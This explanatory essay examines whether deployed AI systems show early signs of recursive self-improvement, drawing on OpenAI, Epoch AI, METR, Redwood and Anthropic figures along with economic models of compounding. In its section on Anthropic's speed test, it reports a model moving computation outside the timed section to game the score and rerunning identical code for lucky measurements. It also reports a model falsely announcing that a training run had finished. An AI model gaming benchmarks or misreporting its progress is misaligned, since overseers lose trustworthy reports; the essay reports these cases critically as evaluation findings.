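# Early signs of recursive self-improvement in deployed AI systems, and whether institutions are ready to steer it

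## What recursive self-improvement means and what would count as an early sign

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improved generation is better at making the next. For decades it was a thought experiment. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for US federal law: "We also see early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". The blueprint explains RSI in passing as the situation "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI".

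By September OpenAI was using a different threshold for recursive self-improvement. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), granted in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI was already speeding up parts of the research behind the next models, but wrote, "This is not recursive self-improvement". He saw the speedup only as evidence of where things are heading.

Both statements can be true because they use the term differently. In the wide sense, RSI begins as soon as AI speeds up AI development, so a chatbot that helps an engineer repair a training script would count, though barely. The strict sense requires AI systems to drive successive generations on their own, which Lehane says is not happening today. Official and press usage tends toward the strict sense. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's body for testing advanced models, published its *Technical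 primer* on 30 November 2026. The primer uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research and development to AI systems, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation that needs no human intervention. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an explainer for the news site Axios, also includes the absence of human guidance in the definition.

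Neither boundary marks exactly where problems would begin, because a loop could become self-reinforcing while people still work in it, or stall after they are gone. It therefore helps to use separate terms. AI research automation means handing research tasks to AI, whether or not anything speeds up. RSI means the loop itself, and full RSI means a loop that needs no human work.

The worry about recursive self-improvement dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better ones, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and disputes modern versions of the argument. Good's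 argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how much harder the next improvement would be to find, and the current debate is about these questions.

### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, builds a model in stages. Pre-training fits a very large neural network to text, code and other data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. After that, the developer tests and releases the model. Alongside these few enormous training runs, researchers carry out many more small experiments to look for changes to the data, the network or the training method that will still help at full scale.

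Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks this work into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a US database that describes about a thousand occupations task by task. The tasks fall into six categories, which the website Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For example, a team might decide that a new way of filtering training data deserves some compute (the processing power that trains and runs models). It would then design an experiment to test whether the filter works, build the filter and the test, run the training job, analyse whether the gain is real or noise, and communicate the result to whoever chooses what goes into the large training run.

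Each category includes several narrower tasks. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training jobs and intervening when something goes wrong, maintaining large clusters of chips, and keeping the customer-facing service stable. Epoch AI's staff rated every task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person directs it closely and combines the results. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the work.

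Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and a list of what human researchers do may be a poor guide if AI systems make progress in some other way. An AI-run laboratory might not need memos, for example. The list is still useful for checking what other measurements cover. It is fairly easy to test whether an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor, can fine-tune a small model. It is much harder to test whether the agent can manage five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. The "decide" work depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. If AI automates "build" and "run" but not "decide", a company's statistics can look spectacular while the pace of discovery increases much less.

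### A ladder of evidence

An observation deserves the name "early sign" only if it is more likely when a self-reinforcing loop is forming than when AI is just a very useful tool. Plenty of impressive observations fail that test, since a very useful tool would produce them too. It helps to line up the claims that people run together, from weakest to strongest:

1. AI systems do AI research tasks.
2. Researchers produce more with AI than they would without it (researcher uplift).
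3. Models improve faster than they did in some earlier reference period (progress acceleration).
4. AI is the cause of the faster progress, as opposed to more chips, more staff or more money.
5. The gains feed the next round, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

Success at one step may not lead to the next. An agent may finish a task but leave its user with an afternoon of checking. Researchers may write far more code without speeding up research, because coding was never what limited their progress. Models may improve faster because the company doubled its data centres rather than because AI helped. AI may also cause a real speed-up that happens only once and then levels off, as a better compiler would.

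Compute growth is especially easy to mistake for self-improvement right now, because companies are using a great deal of processing power to run thousands of agents at once on problems they can measure. Nathan Lambert (2026), who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, is one of the more careful sceptics of the RSI loop. In *Where I stand on RSI*, he warns against attributing the resulting jumps in performance to RSI, because giving models more compute while they work is a fairly predictable way to get better results. Almost as often, people fail to distinguish between AI speeding up AI research and that speedup compounding. Cotra (2026) separates the two in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where the title asserts acceleration but the forecast of superintelligence within a year is explicitly conditional on "if acceleration compounds".

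*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics that include the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, and how researchers divide their time. Both help measure how far AI has replaced human labour, so they sit low on the ladder. Evidence of compounding, at the top, would be a rate of progress that keeps rising with each model generation even after subtracting the contribution of added chips and staff. No developer holds its chips and staff constant, which is a large part of why compounding is so hard to detect.

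### Why a tenfold speed-up does not make research ten times faster

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, gives the gain for a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours become 8, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did those 80 hours of work instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, and the project would be only five times faster.

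The law assumes that the remaining work stays fixed, and research is not quite like that. A team with unlimited cheap experiments might get by with less careful thought about each one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this in. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, models AI research as a range of tasks, of which AI can do a share $\alpha$. People concentrate on the rest. A parameter $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, describes how far more output on some tasks can make up for less on others. With unlimited automated labour, research capacity then tops out at

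$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the human staff could do alone. As $\sigma$ approaches zero this becomes Amdahl's ceiling, and 80% automation gives a factor of five. At the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the same 80% gives a ceiling of roughly sixty. That is a very large difference to hang on one parameter, and it explains some of the talking past each other about bottlenecks. Both camps can agree that a fifth of the work still needs people and disagree by an order of magnitude about what follows.

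### The compounding condition

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up. For the top of the ladder, we need a rule for what happens when that speed-up produces better AI, which then does more research.

Let $S$ stand for software quality: how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can deliver. Suppose AI already does all the research. Then the research workforce grows along with $S$, since better software means more or better automated researchers on the same chips. Write the growth rate of $S$ as

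$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{\,a-b},$$

where $k$ is a constant, $a$ is the return to research effort (below 1 if extra researchers mostly duplicate each other) and $b$ is how fast ideas get harder to find. The workforce pushes growth up through $a$, and the depletion of easy ideas pulls it down through $b$. Growth speeds up only if $r = a/b$ is greater than 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle" from the researcher Ajeya Cotra for what happens on either side of that line.

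If $b = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, each doubling of $S$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, so progress is twice as fast after five doublings. At $r = 0.8$, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.87, so progress is half as fast after five. When $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and in the equation infinitely many doublings fit into a little less than eight times the length of the first. Some other limit would stop this before then. But the first doubling or two look nearly the same at both values of $r$, so an outside observer would struggle to tell whether progress was on the accelerating curve or the slowing one.

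Progress could still be fast if $r$ is below 1. The arrival of a huge automated workforce would give research a large boost whatever the value of $r$, and models could improve a lot before that boost faded.

### What anyone knows about r

No laboratory has automated all of its research, so researchers have to infer $r$ from research that still depends on people. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows at a steady rate, the two forces in the equation must have balanced, and $r$ is the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of research effort. In a hypothetical case where software quality triples every year while research effort doubles, $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 2$, or about 1.6.

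Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and concluded that software has probably been improving faster than effort has grown. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Ho and Whitfill's more recent central estimates of $r$, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

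Those conditions are far from certain, and the measurements behind them are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* plots the returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It finds a substantial probability of compounding, but the estimates range from below 1 to above it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms, and that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that pay off more at larger scale. If so, some of the apparent return on researchers' effort is really a return on buying more chips, and an automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips would not get it.

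Tadepalli's calibration is the most useful of these, mainly because it splits the condition in two. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and raising it is like adding more automated researchers. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread thinly over more and more tasks. An explosion needs a return above 1 on both, and Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In this model, the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough, but it doesn't have to reach zero.

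In simulations that draw every input from its range of uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. Tadepalli rightly doesn't read this as a forecast. It is more informative that the share rises from zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The companies could measure this rate at the frontier, or at least measure it far better than outsiders can.

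These papers also come from a small group of people working with a small body of data, so they are not independent evidence that $r > 1$. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the Chan paper with, among others, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Tadepalli takes efficiency figures from the existing literature.

### The compute objection

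The discussion so far has covered only the thinking that goes into research. Researchers also run experiments, which use chips. If a million automated researchers have the same number of chips for experiments as a thousand human researchers, most of them may be waiting to run their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a question of whether more research labour can make up for a lack of compute. If the two substitute well (an elasticity above 1), an explosion looks at least possible, and the question is again whether $r$ exceeds 1. If they substitute badly, total research effort has an upper bound no matter how many automated researchers there are. An explosion would then require software progress to feed on itself so strongly that a human staff of constant size could have set it off, which the paper describes as fairly implausible.

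The data are not enough to tell which case holds. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is not possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at full scale, but they can already extrapolate from very small ones, and further research could improve that extrapolation. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them over time. They add that a result that takes a three-month training run today need not take three months later.

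These replies show that the bottleneck could loosen, but not that it would loosen fast enough. Tadepalli's model leaves out both experimental and training compute, and a hard limit on either could only lower the 49% figure.

### Two deployed systems

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions are used to generate the next round of proposals. Google used it to optimize a kernel (a small, heavily used routine that runs on the chip) in the software that trains Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by about 1%.

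AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is an unusually clear case of AI improving AI. Anyone with access can time the kernel before and after, so there is little doubt about what caused the gain. The gain can also feed back into AlphaEvolve, since a Gemini model trained faster can power a later version. A 23% speed-up of the kernel saved 1% of total training time, which by Amdahl's law means the kernel took up about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5%. Doubling the speed of training through 1% gains would take about seventy of them, each from a routine that nobody had yet optimized. AlphaEvolve therefore shows AI doing a research task and causing a small gain, but one kernel can't show whether the next gain will be easier or harder to achieve.

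OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and described it as instrumental in creating itself. Its contribution was much broader than in the previous case, but almost none of it was measured. According to the OpenAI text in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), the research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that same release. Codex tracked patterns throughout training, proposed fixes, and built applications that let researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. Early versions helped to improve the training of later ones. In Epoch AI's terms, this work is mostly "run" and "analyse", with some "build".

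Many OpenAI staff said that their jobs had changed fundamentally within two months, which is some evidence of uplift. But the account doesn't estimate how long the work would have taken without Codex. A model could be called "instrumental" whether it saved the team a year or two weeks of debugging. Judging whether the gains compound would require knowing whether GPT-5.3-Codex sped up work on its successor by more than its predecessor had sped up work on GPT-5.3-Codex, and by enough to make up for the remaining problems being harder.

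Chan and colleagues point out that this kind of feedback is older than AI. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. That loop has run for decades, with more and more engineers involved. AI could be different because the product may do a larger share of the work of making its replacement. We would expect to see a single turn of the loop, even a striking one, whether or not AI differs in this way, so it is more useful to measure how that share and its effect change from one turn to the next.

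### Lossy self-improvement

*Lossy self-improvement*, which Lambert published in Interconnects in March 2026, says RSI requires that models keep producing better models, that each improvement is larger than the last, and that the process does not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert thinks the loop is real but expects friction to break all three conditions, and expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight.

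Part of the friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can keep lowering one error score for as long as it runs, but the best researchers make many ideas work together at scale, and over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last one to three per cent of performance. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from thirty or forty, but very few people could come up with 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Money and politics add more friction, because someone has to decide which project gets a billion dollars' worth of compute, and Lambert does not expect an AI to make that decision.

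This seems right to both optimists and sceptics as a description of early 2026, but it is a weaker argument against compounding than it appears.

The compounding condition allows for losses in the loop. Agents that duplicate each other's work lower $a$, exhausted ideas raise $b$, and decisions that only people can make belong to the human-only share in Tadepalli's model. Growth can still accelerate if the improvement that remains after all these losses is large enough. Lambert may well be right that it isn't, but that depends on the size of parameters the essay does not estimate.

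Some evidence also suggests that taste may not stay human. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed more accurately than human experts did. By September Lambert accepted that the cycle of designing and testing experiments could soon run ten times faster, but he doubted that forming hypotheses and building intuition would. The forecasts he relays in the same post differ. John Schulman expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, and Charlie O'Neill expects five to ten, because people still have to absorb the results and choose the next experiment. Lambert says he would change his mind if AI made foundational breakthroughs that took imagination, but not if thousands of agents worked through problems people already know how to state.

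### Whose self?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. A model produces text and code, some signal marks part of that output as good, and a company trains on the result, so the model does not rewrite itself. In coding and mathematics, the signal can come from a program that checks whether an answer is right. Salvaggio doubts that success there carries over to choosing research questions or abandoning a dead end, where no check that simple is available. Agents that share the same training also tend to converge on the same tasks, and Salvaggio compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

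According to Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, most of today's "self-improving" agents improve their own workflow (their prompts, tools, memory and code) without changing the underlying model. It distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement proper, which would change how the next model gets built, including its data, architecture and training. An agent that keeps better notes is improving itself in a sense, but it does not change $S$ much.

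One reply is that the loop doesn't need a self, because the thing that improves can be a whole company, with its models, chips, staff and stock of training tasks. The equation applies equally well to a company. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) argues in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that a crude version is already running. Specialist firms hire experts to turn their work into practice tasks with success criteria, and frontier developers buy thousands of these for reinforcement learning. AI agents are now improving every part of that process.

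This answers the question about the self but not the one about the signal. In that example, a human expert still designs the task and decides what counts as doing it well. AI can make each expert's judgment go further, and the company as a whole may improve faster every year as a result, but that judgment still comes from outside the loop. A measurement of research automation would need to capture, among other things, how long experts have to keep supplying it, which a count of AI-written code does not.

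## Anthropic's internal figures on AI writing code and running experiments

Anthropic has published a count of AI-written code and some attempts to measure judgement, which are rarer. In May 2026, the company promised more detail on how much AI tools had sped up its own work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published on 4 June, reports that overall Claude does well at pursuing goals set by others but still has large gaps in choosing goals itself.

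### Who writes the code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly claimed 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined an earlier version of that claim and concluded that it held for some teams but not for the whole company.

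The share of lines of code written by AI belongs on the bottom step of the ladder because it shows only that AI is doing a task. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now spends the day correcting 100 lines from Claude, the share has risen from zero to 100%, but the engineer is no more productive.

Output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The figure had been flat from 2021 through 2024. It started to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

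Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No one was going to spend that long on those errors, so the estimate is a poor measure of what the fixes were worth.

### Success as judged by another Claude

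Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code does what an employee asked. A second Claude reads the session and counts it as a success if Claude Code clearly completed the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The figures for easier tasks come from *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article that takes them from Anthropic's chart. Between September 2025 and May 2026, success rose from 65% to 90% on routine tasks and from under 40% to over 80% on substantial ones.

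In one open-ended case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the same work would take a person two to three days.

The trend is probably real, since a lenient judge alone is unlikely to produce a 50-point rise. But the tasks vary with what employees bring each month, and a session without corrections looks much the same whether the work was right or nobody checked it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the testing report published with the model) describes a session in which the model wrongly announced that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the target number for the progress so far. The user noticed the error, but a more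 trusting user would not have, and the judge might well have recorded a success.

### A test with a stopwatch

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025. The system card reports 16.5x for Opus 4.5, 34x for Opus 4.6 and 52x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

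This is the cleanest series in the essay because the task stays fixed and the score is a measured time. The 52 itself means little because, as Anthropic points out, the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and it doesn't carry over to real training. Code that engineers have already tuned has much less room. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

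During this test, Mythos Preview moved all the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores as invalid. In a separate optimization job, the model reran identical code in most of about 160 extra experiments, hoping for a lucky measurement, and described this in its own notes as "pure grind". In a human researcher, this would show poor research judgment regardless of the score.

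The optimization test therefore shows AI doing "build" and "run" work extremely well when the goal is a single number. Lambert, the sceptic from the previous section, already accepts this. In Anthropic's other research example, an April 2026 experiment, Claude agents worked on an alignment problem, but people again chose the question and the scoring rule.

### Can Claude pick the next step?

In the essay's most interesting measurement, Anthropic tried to assess research taste. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended questions, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a point where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out,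 judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better.

Across 129 such moments, Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. These results do not necessarily mean that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

But these moments were chosen because the researcher had, in hindsight, made a bad choice, which tilts the comparison in the models' favor. Anthropic also checked 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

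The two results can be combined. Suppose a share $d$ of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. Mythos Preview's overall rate of beating the researcher would then be roughly

$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d),$$

which reaches 50% only when $d$ is about 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong on more than two-thirds of their decisions before swapping in Claude's judgement broke even. Real decisions don't sort neatly into two bins, and Anthropic gives the 20% for its models together, so this is only a rough calculation. It still reverses the impression that the 64% gives on its own.

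The check also makes it less likely that the judge just prefers Claude's style, since a judge with that bias would have favoured Claude on the strong moments too. But the judge knew how the human's path ended, and nobody tried the model's suggestion. Even with the check, a plausible suggestion that would have failed could still beat a human idea that the judge knew had failed.

The comparison between models on the same 129 moments still holds. With a sample that small, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Claude appears to be getting better at noticing when a line of work is going wrong. Researchers could use that as a second opinion today, long before Claude could run the project. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000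 Claude Code sessions, found a matching division of labour, in which people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

### Four times as productive?

None of these figures measures researcher uplift, the second step of the ladder. To gauge it, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and how they affect developers' work.

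In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The result is out of date for current tools, but the 40-point gap between belief and measurement is still relevant to every survey since. If the same gap applied to Anthropic's staff, a perceived fourfold gain (tasks taking 75% less time) would be a real saving of 35%, or a gain of about 1.5x. There is no particular reason to expect an error of that size, since Anthropic's staff know the tools far better, but the calculation shows how much a fourfold estimate depends on people judging their own time well.

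METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial, collecting more than 800 tasks from 57 developers starting in August 2025. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, again with an interval that included zero.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which would have shown a large effect. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse. The best method for measuring uplift therefore became unreliable just as uplift became important, and much of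 the remaining evidence comes from surveys.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed (how much longer their work would have taken without AI) and value (how much more valuable their output is now). An engineer who builds an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed but perhaps very little value. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys were thinking about the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers. If the ratio of value to speed were the same at Anthropic, fourfold speed would correspond to between 1.9x and 2.7x in value.

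Even the value answers may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 result best, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though they may have overcorrected. METR advises companies to define the question carefully and to ask managers, who see a whole team's output. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

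Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the 4x claim means. On one reading, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if every technical employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, as it is with its current AI. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration and thinks 4x is very unlikely. It guesses about 1.55x, and believes well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If it came to believe the 4x figure, it would shorten its median forecast for a fully automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years.

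The 1.55x guess is low-confidence and isn't backed by a published measurement, so it doesn't refute the survey. The objection about what the survey's figure means is stronger, because a quick poll could have picked up any of three very different things: doing last week's tasks four times as fast, having four times as many staff, or having everyone work four times as fast.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

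Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, avoids asking anyone how productive they feel and works from the code instead. Suppose researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time coding before AI, and now produce $M$ times as much code. In a standard economic model of production (Cobb-Douglas), total research output rises by

$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, researcher uplift is about 2.8x, even if AI helps with nothing except code.

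The uplift estimate depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers should shift their time towards thinking, and could produce eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The freed time goes into other research, and uplift is 2.75x. If code is a very good substitute, researchers should spend nearly all their time coding, so producing eight times the code requires only a 4.2-fold gain per hour, and uplift is 3.07x. When Kwa lets AI speed up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the range falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

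The model is based on the assumption that the new code is valuable because researchers chose to spend time producing it. That inference fails if they produce it because it is fun, or because leaving an agent idle feels like a waste. Kwa lists this as one reason the true figure could be below 2x, along with barely useful code and verbosity. One example of barely useful code at METR was redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

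METR's 2025 trial provides some data on verbosity. Developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task as those working without it. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa replies that Anthropic's output rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times within two quarters. Most code was already AI-written when that rise began, so wordier code can't explain much of it.

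The value of $\beta$ is at least as questionable. Kwa picked 50% because it was roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. If coding takes up only a third of researchers' time, the basic formula gives exactly 2x. With the verbosity correction, it gives about 1.6x, which is close to Redwood's guess. Kwa gives a central estimate of 2.5x and acknowledges that others at METR disagree. The public evidence seems to support an uplift of 1.5x to 3x at most, which would be large but still well short of 4x.

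### From uplift to faster progress

Faster researchers don't produce proportionally faster progress, because experiments need compute. Redwood Research approximates the speed of research as

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is serial labour acceleration and $C$ is the growth in compute for experiments. It then assumes that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, and bigger training runs for the rest. With compute held fixed, the claimed 4x would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. On the same formula Kwa's 2.5x gives roughly 1.4, and Redwood's own 1.55x gives roughly 1.2. The exponents are guesses too. Redwood finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put the result for 4x anywhere between 1.3 and 2.1.

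Anthropic agrees that progress has not doubled, but thinks doubling is much further away. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it estimates that doubling would take an uplift about ten times the survey's, or around 40x. Redwood puts the requirement at about 5.3x, and Kwa, looking at research speed alone, puts it at 3.5x. Anthropic has not published the model behind its number. Redwood suspects that Anthropic either has a very different view of how research works or doesn't take the survey figure literally.

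The same system card reports that, in the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller or different from what people had first thought. Sometimes what looked like a discovery was the model reliably carrying out a plan that a person had specified. This is one company's account of its own model, but it deserves more attention than the multipliers because Anthropic checked claims about specific achievements rather than relying on general impressions.

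Newer figures support the same conclusion but are less precise. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of merged production code and that AI has made internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company had an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release. Figures about public models can therefore lag behind what staff are using.

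### The queue for code review

As Claude writes more code, human review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company identifies as an example of Amdahl's law. Similarly, staff now generate far more proposals and prototypes than the company can pursue.

Anthropic has responded in part by having Claude review code as well. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but most would still have gotten through. Claude is also increasingly reviewing code that Claude wrote, so the reviewer and the writer may miss the same kinds of errors.

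The essay describes three futures. In the first, the trend stalls, either because scaling turns out not to produce research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since no capability it measures has yet departed from its trend. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic believes AI development is heading this way. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which the supply of compute determines the pace of progress, and small flaws in alignment could either be fixed or grow from one generation to the next.

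The statement "We have not yet seen that curve bend" is less reassuring, or less alarming, than it sounds, because early doublings look almost the same whether growth is about to speed up or slow down, as the compounding equation showed.

The essay also argues that even if Claude never acquires good taste, a conservative reading of the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". That conclusion skips several steps of the ladder. If people keep 5% of the work and Claude does the rest instantly, Amdahl's law allows a one-time twentyfold speedup. For the gains to compound, the human share would have to keep shrinking, or abundant automated work would have to replace human judgement. The essay's only relevant figure comes from the next-step test, in which the researchers' good decisions still usually beat Claude's.

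### Is it marketing?

The essay appeared days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and soon after its valuation reached $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected the essay was an attempt to stir up hype. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company's conditional support for a coordinated slowdown was a genuine call for one. He also said that more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

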